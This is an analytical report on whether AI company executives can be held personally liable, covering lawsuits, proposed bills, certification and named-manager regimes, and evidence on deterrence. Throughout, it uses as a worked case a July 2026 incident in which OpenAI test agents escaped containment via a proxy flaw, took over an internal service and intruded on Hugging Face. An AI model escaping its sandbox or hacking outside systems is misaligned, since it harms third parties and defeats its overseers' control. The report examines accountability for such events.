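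Rellas settled, and the FTC issued its final order in January 2023. The order imposed no fine, but if he runs another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has a proper security programme. The penalty for breaking an FTC order can exceed $50,000 per violation. The FTC can seek an order against an individual who took part in an unfair or deceptive practice or had authority to control it, so it does not always have to prove what the person knew.

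The FTC could use the same approach against an AI executive whose product leaked users' data or whose company made false safety promises. Applying it to an AI agent's attack on another business would be harder, because the FTC mainly protects consumers.

Florida and Texas have gone further and sued Altman. Florida's ten-count consumer-protection suit, filed in June, seeks to make him personally liable for harm caused by ChatGPT, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). By late October, the Texas attorney general had sued him and OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

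These are allegations, and the states will have to connect Altman to the conduct. His public statements may make that easier. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2002 that a company's representatives can be personally liable under the state's main consumer-protection statute for misrepresentations they make in the course of their work. A chief executive who personally vouches for a product's safety is therefore more exposed to liability than one who leaves such claims to the marketing department.

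Elon Musk's lawsuit seeks to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their posts, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk seeks removal of OpenAI's Altman, Brockman in lawsuit* (2026). That penalty would matter to any chief executive, although the case has nothing to do with dangerous models. Musk accuses the two of misleading him into giving about $38 million to what he thought would remain a non-profit. The trial opened on 27 April, according to Business Today's *Scam Altman, Greg Stockman* (2026), and Altman was still chief executive when Texas sued.

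No government is known to have charged or sued an executive over the July intrusion. That may change, as more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the intrusion, Axios reported in August.

### Who actually pays

An executive who loses in court may pay nothing. Delaware law allows a company to reimburse its directors and officers (indemnification), to buy liability insurance for them, and to put a clause in its charter excusing them from damages for carelessness. Each protection has limits:

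| What the executive faces | Can the company pay? | Can an insurer pay? | Can the charter excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages to an outsider for negligence | Yes, if the executive acted in good faith | Usually, though many policies exclude injuries and property damage | No |
| A claim of carelessness that shareholders bring for the company | Legal costs only | Usually | Yes for directors, no for officers |
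| An oversight claim based on bad faith | Legal costs at most | Often for a settlement, rarely after a court finds deliberate wrongdoing | No |
| A criminal fine | Only if the executive acted in good faith and had no reason to think the conduct was illegal | Rarely | No |
| Prison or a ban from the industry | No | No | No |

A company can also pay the executive's legal fees during the case if the executive promises to repay any money they turn out not to be entitled to. Insurance is especially valuable in shareholder suits because an insurer can pay a settlement that the company is not allowed to pay. Most of these suits settle before a court finds deliberate wrongdoing, which would end the coverage.

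These protections make damages a weaker deterrent, though executives still have to give evidence and may lose their reputations. The protections also help companies recruit directors, who might otherwise refuse to serve at a company whose products could cause billions of dollars of harm.

### Which of the five harms leave an executive exposed?

Misuse by customers carries the most immediate risk of personal liability, because Florida and Texas are already suing Altman over what ChatGPT tells its users. Both states rely on consumer-protection law, which suits cases where a chatbot harms the person using it but is much less suited to cases where a fraudster uses a model against strangers.

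An executive normally commits no crime if someone steals the company's model weights or if a hostile state uses its model by deception. Shareholders might have an oversight claim after a theft if the executive consciously ignored security warnings. Knowingly serving a sanctioned or restricted customer can be a crime, as can wilfully exporting without a licence required under ITAR.

The largest gap in personal liability is for harm caused by a developer's own AI agents. The hacking law requires an intention that perhaps nobody had, there is no AI offence to which the responsible corporate officer doctrine could apply, and a negligence claim needs evidence that the company mostly holds. An executive whose reckless decision has not yet hurt anyone faces almost no personal liability, unless he or she lied about it to investors, consumers or the government.

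Much of this law also gives executives a reason not to know too much. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it. A documented risk assessment can help defend against a charge of recklessness, but the same record could identify the executive to sue. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor must prove that it was deliberate, which is difficult when a chief executive has left safety testing to other people.

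## What new forms of personal accountability have been proposed?

To close some of the gaps in existing law, two senators have announced a bill on hacking by AI agents, and an investor, an economist and several members of Congress have called for other penalties. Congress could also copy two rules that already apply outside AI. American chief executives must certify their companies' financial reports, and British banks must tell regulators which manager is responsible for each part of the business.

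### What a law has to settle

A law on personal accountability can hold liable anyone who took part in a bad decision, whoever holds a particular office, or a manager the company named beforehand. Punishing the participants seems fairest, but investigators then have to work out who decided what inside a large company. Punishing the office-holder avoids that work but risks punishing somebody who could not have known about the decision.

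An executive's duty can be to prevent a harm, follow a procedure or tell the truth. A duty to tell the truth is the easiest to enforce, since prosecutors can compare a signed statement with the company's records. A duty to take "reasonable" precautions can still apply as technology changes, but an executive may not find out what was reasonable until a court decides.

The required mental state largely determines how many executives a law can hold liable. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a claimant does not have to prove fault (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm had in mind serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks, and that liability would fall on developers and deployers, which are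 normally companies. Strict liability is much harder to justify when the penalty is prison, as the judges in the DeCosters' egg case recognised.

Lawmakers also have to choose between punishing harm and punishing rule violations. Suppose two companies restart a test without finding out why their agents escaped, and only one company's agents then attack anyone. If the law requires harm, only that company's executive faces a penalty, although both executives made the same decision. A law against restarting the test would cover both, but someone would first have to write a rule about when tests can be restarted.

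Penalties range from fines and lost bonuses to industry bans and prison. Some laws forbid companies from reimbursing executives' fines. It also matters who enforces the rules, because prosecutors usually get involved after an incident, whereas a specialist regulator can ask for documents at any time. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to the operators and developers of AI agents. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

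Both provisions seem designed to avoid the current need to prove that someone meant to enter the victim's computer. Under the bill, it would be enough that an operator meant to run the agent and the damage was caused recklessly.

It is less clear whose recklessness counts, because a program has no legal state of mind. Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a court would probably ask whether the operator had ignored a serious risk.

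The developer provision is broader. "Had reason to know" covers a developer that did not know but should have, which is a form of negligence. In a newspaper article before the announcement, Hawley described a narrower rule. MeriTalk reports that he wrote that prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The difference would matter most to a start-up that builds an agent on another company's model, because frontier developers test how well their models can hack and could hardly deny knowing what they are capable of.

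A case against a frontier developer would therefore depend mainly on whether its safeguards were reasonable. In negligence cases, courts often decide this by weighing the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and severity of the harm. Requiring a second person to approve the restart of a test might delay it by a few hours. Cutting a test off from the internet is a greater burden if the agents need to download software. A court would probably also look at what other developers do, although there are only a few of them and their practices change within months.

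The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. If officials heard about a dangerous test, an injunction could stop it much sooner than a criminal trial could punish those responsible.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion article, compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use one of their cars for a getaway. The comparison has some force when a customer misuses an agent, though even then a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. It does not fit the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI was running its own agents and no third party misused them. The article also objects that heavy liability would slow American companies in their competition with China.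 Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing also stressed the need to compete, according to Roll Call.

Reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had "plans" to do so. Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. It probably won't advance this late in a Congress, as RedState predicted.

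### Could it send the head of a company to prison?

Murphy says the new offences could lead to prison, which the title of his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, also mentions. A court cannot imprison a company, so his claim depends on whether a person can commit these offences. Press accounts mention no separate offence for executives. Hawley's earlier GUARD Act also focuses on companies. It would impose criminal penalties on those whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

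Unless the new bill defines "operator" and "developer" to include company heads, prosecutors would have to rely on general criminal law. The existing hacking offences apply to "whoever" commits them, whether a person or a company, so an executive who personally ordered a test might count as an operator. Prosecutors could also charge an executive with knowingly helping the company commit the offence. Neither approach would work well against a chief executive who left testing to others.

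Congress could change this by defining "person" in the AI bill to include "any responsible corporate officer", as the Clean Water Act's criminal provisions do. Prosecutors could then charge a chief executive who had authority over a model's safeguards and failed to make sure they were reasonable. Combined with the "reason to know" standard, this definition could mean prison for negligence, which would make Murphy's claim accurate. Congress would be wise to keep the maximum sentence short, because a long one would invite a constitutional challenge.

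### Khanna, Tsetis and Baker

Representative Khanna called for "liability or criminal sanction" for people who create an AI that does illegal things, without specifying a required mental state. Taken literally, his proposal would punish careful developers as well as reckless ones. But he was speaking in a video and may well have expected a bill to add the missing conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also wants to ban AI that can improve itself. An executive could break that ban before any harm occurred.

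Another California Democrat, Ted Lieu, urged the House speaker to call lawmakers back to Washington to pass safety rules. In July he and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill, which would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems. The duty would fall on companies, but a later law could make a particular officer responsible for it.

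Tsetis comes closer to describing conduct that a law could punish. He thinks executives should face consequences if they release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He does not want to punish every failure, and he leaves it to others to decide whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, which such rules could hurt. His former business sold hair-growth supplements, which come under the same food and drug law that prosecutors used against the supermarket president John Park.

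Underfunding would be the hardest of these to turn into an offence. A court would have to decide how large a safety budget should be, and a company could spend generously on a team whose advice it ignored. Hiding a danger is much easier to define. In California, a manager who knows of certain serious concealed dangers in a product or business practice and fails to report them within fifteen days already commits a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. That law covers only dangers of death or serious injury that an agency already regulates, so it would not have applied to the July intrusion.

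Baker's main contribution, in Common Dreams, is to suggest that state prosecutors bring cases against AI companies. He does not trust President Trump's Justice Department to prosecute the companies in the public interest, and expects it would more likely seek a payoff for dropping the case. He imagines three disasters that state prosecutors might handle: an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, AI falsifies the results of a drug trial, or AI scrambles a bank's records beyond repair.

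State prosecutors' chances of conviction would vary widely across these cases. The traffic deaths could support a manslaughter charge, which in many states requires only recklessness or gross carelessness. In the bank case, prosecutors would probably need a state hacking law, and Dickinson Wright notes that such laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. A fraud charge over the drug trial would also require that somebody knew the data were false. Baker's approach is therefore most promising when people die, and it would add little in a case like Hugging Face.

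### The White House Accord

The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September it announced that AI executives had signed one, which LaCasse identifies as the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Tsetis summarises its terms as internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. According to Roll Call, the document also says that "every company" is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It sets no penalty for executives whose companies ignore the terms.

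The accord could still have some legal effect if a company falsely advertises that it follows the commitments. Ohm told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could be one basis for holding AI companies accountable.

In shareholder lawsuits, a board committee on safety would also help directors show that they had a system for hearing about serious problems. But directors warned through the committee could not later claim that nobody told them, and the minutes would show what the chief executive had told the board.

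### Making an executive sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that they know of no material falsehood in it and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the internal controls meant to bring important information to their attention, and confirm that they have told the auditors about any significant weaknesses in those controls.

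An executive who certifies a report knowing it does not meet the law's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. For wilful violations, the maximum is twenty years and $5 million. An honest mistake is not a crime. Many chief executives ask their subordinates to sign similar certificates for their departments, so a manager who knows of a problem must either report it or sign a false statement.

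Congress could require the same signature on a safety report. But model safety has no standard comparable to the detailed ones accountants use to judge whether accounts are accurate. A certificate that only called the company's tests "safe" would be almost impossible to prove false. A better rule would make the executive certify facts, such as a complete list of serious incidents, the safeguards that staff switched off and who approved each decision.

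In 2024, California came close to requiring an executive's signature on AI developers' annual compliance statements. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An early version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones that August. Under the final version, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the state attorney general, including an explanation of how that officer had checked the company's compliance.

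Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it would give the public a "false sense of security" and did not distinguish enough between different uses of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Although neither objection was about the signature, the narrower law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents but does not require an executive to vouch for either.

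### Naming the manager in advance

Britain introduced its senior managers regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to most financial firms. A firm must give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators must approve each one before they start. If the firm then breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job.

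The regulators must prove that the steps were inadequate, but not that the manager knew about the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016. The firm may not pay a manager's fine or insure against it. A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and behaved far worse than could reasonably be expected.

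The Online Safety Act 2023 applies a similar idea to social media and other online services. When the regulator, Ofcom, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure a proper answer. If the company commits an offence by failing to answer or by lying, and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this, the manager can go to prison for up to two years. Company officers can also be guilty of an offence if the company disobeys certain Ofcom orders on child safety with their consent or through their neglect.

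These British offences punish managers for what they do after the regulator contacts the company, so prosecutors do not have to show that an executive's decision harmed a user. A similar rule for AI incidents would give one person at each developer a strong reason to answer investigators fully. Such a rule would have been useful after July, when most of the evidence about OpenAI's decisions came from OpenAI.

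| Measure | Who can be liable | What triggers liability | What a prosecutor or regulator must prove about state of mind | Heaviest penalty for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act: operators | Whoever runs the agent | Hacking damage or loss | The operator knowingly ran the agent, and somebody was reckless | Prison, if a person can be an "operator" |
| AI Agent Accountability Act: developers | Whoever builds the agent | Missing safeguards against hacking | The developer knew or had reason to know the agent could hack | Prison, if a person can be a "developer" |
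| Sarbanes-Oxley certificate | Chief executive and chief financial officer | A false certificate | The signer knew the report did not comply | 20 years and $5 million |
| UK senior managers regime | The manager responsible for the area | A breach of the rules by the firm | Nothing, if the manager's steps were unreasonable | A ban and an unlimited fine |
| Online Safety Act information offence | The manager named to Ofcom | The company fails to answer or lies | Nothing, if the manager did not take all reasonable steps | 2 years |

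### The July intrusion under the bill

Suppose the AI Agent Accountability Act had been in force in July 2026, and a prosecutor wanted to charge a hypothetical head of testing at OpenAI who was in charge of the cybersecurity evaluations. (A new law could not apply to the real events, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.)

To use the operator offence, the prosecutor would first have to show that the head of testing was an operator. That might not be difficult if the executive had ordered the tests. It also would not be hard to show that the executive knew the agents were running.

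The prosecutor would then need to prove damage or loss. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. But the hacking law counts the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing a break-in as a loss, so the absence of lasting damage would probably not be a defense.

The main dispute would be whether the head of testing was reckless. The tests restarted on 7 July, two days after responders found signs that the agents had taken over an internal service. That restart is better evidence of recklessness than the missing safeguards, which prove little by themselves because OpenAI was deliberately testing the models without them. The prosecutor would have to prove that the head of testing knew of those signs, realised that the agents might attack computers outside the company, and let the tests resume anyway.

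The head of testing would not be treated as knowing what an internal team noticed in May unless somebody had passed it on. The company might be more exposed to liability, because in a 1987 bank case a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been wary of doing this to prove a guilty state of mind.

Under the developer offence, the prosecutor could easily prove knowledge, so the dispute would be about the safeguards. Virtualization Review reports that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, a server that supplies software to other machines. The defence would say that OpenAI could not have fixed a flaw it did not know about. The prosecutor could answer that by 5 July OpenAI had evidence that its agents were breaking into systems, and that a reasonable developer would have found out how before resuming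 the tests.

The prosecutor seems to have the better argument on the restart. But a court would also have to decide whether the duty covers an internal prototype or only agents that a developer supplies to others. A head of testing is hardly the developer of a model in the ordinary sense, so the definition of "developer" would matter even more here than under the operator offence.

### The July intrusion under a certification duty

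A certification duty modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley would not have required a certificate during the crucial week. Large public companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their reports, so the chief executive would have signed the certificate for January to March by 10 May, before anyone noticed an agent reaching the internet. The next certificate would not have been due until 9 August, nearly three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role.

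To convict the chief executive over the May certificate, a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive already knew the company's controls did not work. The controls' failure in June and July would not prove this. The August certificate would be risky for the chief executive only if it left out something investigators had since reported, such as the early warnings.

Requiring a certificate before each high-risk test, or before restarting one after a serious incident, would have worked better. On 7 July the head of testing would have had to sign a statement listing recent incidents and explaining why it was safe to continue. Asking staff for the list should have turned up the takeover of the internal service, and perhaps the warning from May. If the head of testing then signed a statement that left them out, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of a deliberate lie. If the head of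 testing signed without asking anyone, the prosecutor would have to prove deliberate ignorance, unless the law also required signers to explain how they had checked, as SB 1047 would have done.

### The July intrusion under a senior managers duty

A senior managers duty would need another law that set requirements for developers. Suppose that law required developers to keep agents inside their test environment, and OpenAI had told a regulator that its head of testing was responsible for doing so. The regulator would have to prove that the agents got out, that the head of testing was responsible for containment, and that he or she had not taken reasonable steps to prevent or end the escape.

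No one disputes that the agents escaped, and the company's own statement of responsibilities would establish who was in charge. The regulator could then look for ordinary management failures. It could ask whether staff had to tell the head of testing if an agent reached the internet, whether on-call staff could decide by themselves to keep a test running after an alert, as they did on 27 June, and who had to approve a restart after agents took over an internal service. If the answers were poor, it would not help the head of testing to say that nobody had mentioned the message board.

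But the executive could still win the case. A manager may delegate work to competent people, and the regulator would have to judge the precautions by what was known at the time. Written rules for reporting incidents, enough trained staff and evidence that the head of testing had asked about earlier alerts would all help the defense. The fact that the flaw was unknown would also help, at least for the first escape.

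The regulator would find it harder to penalise a chief executive who had chosen a qualified head of testing and checked the work from time to time. But if OpenAI had never made anyone responsible for containment, the regulator could pursue the chief executive for that omission.

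## Does personal liability change how executives run companies?

Evidence from outside AI is mixed on whether personal liability changes executives' decisions. Bankers in nineteenth-century New England took fewer risks when more of their own wealth was at stake, and managers in British banks say that personal accountability has improved behaviour in their industry. But South Korea's threat to jail company heads has had little visible effect on workplace deaths, and American prosecutors seldom charge top executives.

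### Why fining the company may not be enough

Liability normally makes a company careful by making it pay for the harm it causes. This stops working when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person has no more to lose than if the damage were $30,000, so they will take on too many dangerous activities and take too little care. Insurance solves the problem only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. Shavell suggests that the fear of prison might influence people who have too little money to lose, though he adds that imprisonment is costly for society.

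Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give a different reason for personal penalties. Even a company that can pay for all the harm it causes, and so wants careful employees, may be unable to punish careless ones severely enough. In their example, an accident would cost $500,000. Its probability is 4 per cent if an employee is careless and 1 per cent if the employee takes precautions, which require effort the employee values at $2,000. The most the company can do is withhold about $32,000 in wages. Carelessness raises the chance of losing those wages by three percentage points, an expected loss of less than $1,000, so the employee doesn't take the precautions. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, the expected loss from carelessness rises to about $4,000, and the precautions become worthwhile.

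Polinsky and Shavell would make companies pay for every accident but punish individuals only for carelessness. An employee can then avoid punishment by taking the required care, and the state rarely has to imprison anyone. They warn that mistakes by courts weaken the case for punishing individuals, because people who fear wrongful punishment become overcautious or avoid useful work. That would be a real risk in AI, where nobody has settled what care is required.

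### An executive who gains from releasing early

Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion can release a model three months early by skipping its final safety tests. Doing so earns the company an extra $8 billion but creates a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The chief executive owns shares worth $500 million and would gain $30 million from the early release, through a bonus and a higher share price. (All these figures are invented.)

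| | Gain from releasing early | Expected loss from a disaster | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $8 billion | 1% of $2 trillion = $20 billion | −$12 billion |
| Company | $8 billion | 1% of $500 billion = $5 billion | +$3 billion |
| Chief executive | $30 million | 1% of $500 million = $5 million | +$25 million |

The early release is a bad decision for society but a good one for the company and its chief executive, because other people would bear three-quarters of the loss.

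To outweigh a $25 million gain, a personal penalty that applies only after a disaster would have to be as bad as losing $2.5 billion, because the chief executive has a 1 per cent chance of facing it. If prosecutors won only one such case in four, the figure would rise to $10 billion. A fine could not be that severe, since the disaster would already have wiped out the shares. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) regard prison as a second-best option when an individual's assets limit what a fine can do. But a chief executive who would pay $100 million to avoid each year in prison would still accept the risk of a ten-year sentence, which would be as bad as losing $1 billion.

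A penalty for skipping the tests can be far smaller and still deter executives. If a regulator catches half of those who skip them, any penalty worse than losing $50 million is enough. A ban from the industry would probably cost a successful chief executive more than that.

Polinsky and Shavell's company pays for every accident, so it welcomes penalties that make its staff careful. But the AI company in the example makes $3 billion from the early release and could offer its chief executive an extra $100 million to take the personal risk. A law can stop the company from reimbursing a fine, but it is much harder to stop it from paying a higher salary in advance. Personal penalties therefore work best when the company also has a lot to lose.

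### What people in British finance say

The most thorough study of Britain's senior managers regime is the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. It draws on a survey of 140 firms, interviews with practitioners and regulatory data. Of the senior managers who answered, 94 per cent said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, as did 96 per cent of the firms' governance staff. About 70 per cent of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

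*Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, a critical article by Reid for a finance professionals' institute, objects that the sample covered less than a tenth of the firms involved. A sample of that size can be adequate if it is representative. A bigger problem, which the PRA acknowledges, is that regulated firms were answering questions from their regulator. The main question was also about behaviour in the industry generally, so the managers were not reporting changes in their own behaviour.

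UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found that banks had become more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq. It found less evidence of change among more junior staff. Some respondents quoted in UK Finance's *SMCR* complained that the regime made people concentrate on recording decisions.

The best survey evidence comes from the Banking Standards Board, an independent body that asked bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. Ordinary employees have less reason than their bosses to overstate the regime's benefits. But the first survey took place in the year the regime began, there was no comparison group, and the mix of employees surveyed changed over time. Banks may also have been improving for other reasons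 after the scandals that followed the 2008 crisis.

The figures the PRA had on what firms did were less impressive. Firms cut the bonuses of responsible individuals after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the new regime had added to these cuts. In about four and a half years, firms reported only 16 disciplinary actions against senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts.

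Regulators rarely punish anyone either. *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* (Financial Reporter) reports 64 investigations and one enforcement action by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets. More recent FCA figures show that the senior-manager cases it closed between January 2022 and late 2024 led to two penalties or public censures, while 28 ended without formal action. New cases fell from 11 in 2023 to one in 2024. Twenty-three cases were still open, compared with the FCA's 336 investigations into individuals of all kinds (HSF Kramer, 2024).

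These counts could mean that managers behave well or that regulators lack the evidence or will to pursue them. The PRA says it uses the regime mainly for supervision. When it wants a bank to fix something, it asks which senior manager will be responsible, so everyone knows whose career depends on the fix. This might well work without many fines, though perhaps not if managers came to believe they would never be fined.

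Ministers now want to halve the regime's administrative burden. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the UK government plans to remove the statutory requirement to certify less senior staff every year and to let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. Both changes need legislation. Regulators have already made smaller changes, and the FCA (2026) expects one of them to cut the number of certified roles by about 15 per cent. Most firms that responded to the government's consultation saw no clear benefit from the yearly certificates, some of which cover staff with little power to cause harm. But the government is keeping individual accountability for senior managers, which is a reason to start any AI version with a handful of people at each developer.

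### What happened to behaviour

The most convincing evidence that personal liability reduces risk-taking comes from New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s. Bank managers owned shares in their banks, and if a bank failed, its creditors could claim additional money from the shareholders. New state laws protected women's property from such claims, but only if they married after the laws passed, so bankers who had married earlier had more family wealth at stake. The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared the two groups in 2021. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The difference was greatest when the wife came from a wealthy family.

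This study is much better evidence than a survey because it measured what the banks did, and the bankers' wedding dates were unlikely to depend on how they planned to run their banks. It is less useful for predicting the effect of prison, since these bankers risked only money. Their banks' losses were also small enough for a family fortune to cover a significant share, whereas no family fortune would cover much of a $2 trillion loss.

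Studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which American executives certify their companies' accounts, are harder to interpret. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys examined thousands of companies from 1987 to 2005 and found that companies manipulated their accounts less after the Act passed in 2002, but more often cut research or advertising to reach a profit target, which breaks no accounting rule. Executives seem to have become more careful about what they signed and to have manipulated profits in other ways instead. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and stricter rules on internal controls, so the certification requirement may not have caused the improvement.

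Two studies looked at the signature more directly. Shortly before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found that share prices hardly reacted, so investors apparently learned nothing new. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that bank shares rose when executives signed. She suggested that certification may be worth more when outsiders find a company hard to understand. AI developers fit that description, but a rise in share prices doesn't prove that anyone behaved better.

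Prosecutions for false certificates have been rare, and the first big one failed. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge. The company had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and several of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. In 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

South Korea has tried to change how companies are run by threatening to jail their leaders. Its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021, KLRI English translation) punishes "responsible managing officers" if they neglect their safety duties and people are hurt or killed. According to the International Bar Association's *Country Updates* (2024), these officers include chief executives, and the penalties include prison and fines of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000). In 2023, a court jailed the head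 of a steel company for a year.

Asia Business Daily's *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement* reports that companies enlarged their safety departments before the law took effect in January 2022, partly because none wanted to be the first case.

Deaths at work did not fall much where the law applied. It initially covered larger construction projects and workplaces with at least 50 employees. According to the labour ministry, accidents there killed 248 people in 2021, the year before the law took effect, and 244 in 2023. At smaller workplaces, which the law did not yet cover, deaths fell from 435 to 354. Bizhankook reports that building starts fell by about 24 per cent in 2023, so the recent fall in construction deaths may have little to do with the law.

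A strong deterrent should have produced a bigger improvement at the companies whose leaders it threatened, although large and small workplaces differ in many ways and two years is a short time for a new criminal law to change behavior.

Convictions under food and drug law give another reason for caution. In May 2007, three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers to misbranding the drug. Together they paid $34.5 million, and they received probation. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in a case that covered conduct going back to May 2007. Purdue is only one company, but it shows how little may change if the owners keep profiting from the same business and none of the convicted executives goes to prison.

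### Do the right people get punished?

Personal liability can't deter chief executives if prosecutors charge only their subordinates or nobody. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which US prosecutors dropped or postponed charges against companies. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases, and few of those charged were top executives.

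Security chiefs seem especially exposed. A jury convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of hiding a data breach, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Sullivan had told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the breach, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick, and the judge asked why at the sentencing hearing in 2023. Sullivan had misled federal investigators, so he was hardly blameless, but security officers elsewhere could reasonably conclude that they would face charges when their bosses did not.

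The SolarWinds case ended differently. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software and used it to break into the networks of government agencies and businesses. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, claiming they had misled investors about how weak the company's security was. The suit did not name the chief executive. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Brown received no penalty, but he had been a defendant for two years.

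Assigning responsibility in advance is meant to prevent this, and in Britain it has sometimes led regulators to punish a chief executive. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* identifies that manager as Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, whom regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising one of his hires. But when a botched computer migration locked many customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts in 2018, the PRA fined only one individual, the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. He had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly. His £81,620 fine is probably the closest precedent for punishing the head of testing at an AI company.

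The person with the relevant job may be at fault, as Abarca was. But holding that person liable is unfair if they lack the authority or budget to do the job. A law could address this by giving a developer's head of safety the power to stop a release and making the chief executive answer for any decision to overrule them.

### Would people write less down or avoid the job?

A second worry is that executives who fear prison will stop keeping honest records. The SEC's case against Brown relied partly on internal messages and presentations in which he and his colleagues frankly described the company's weaknesses. An engineer who read that complaint might well raise the next problem by phone rather than in writing.

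Evidence from other regimes points to a somewhat different problem, which is that people write plenty down, but some of it is there to defend them later. British managers complained of recording too much, and Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes Korean staff producing paperwork to protect the company's head. An AI developer could end up with thick files on every test and very few frank sentences about whether the model was safe.

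Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a company can also discourage it from monitoring its staff for misconduct. Dropping personal liability would therefore not remove the incentive to ignore misconduct.

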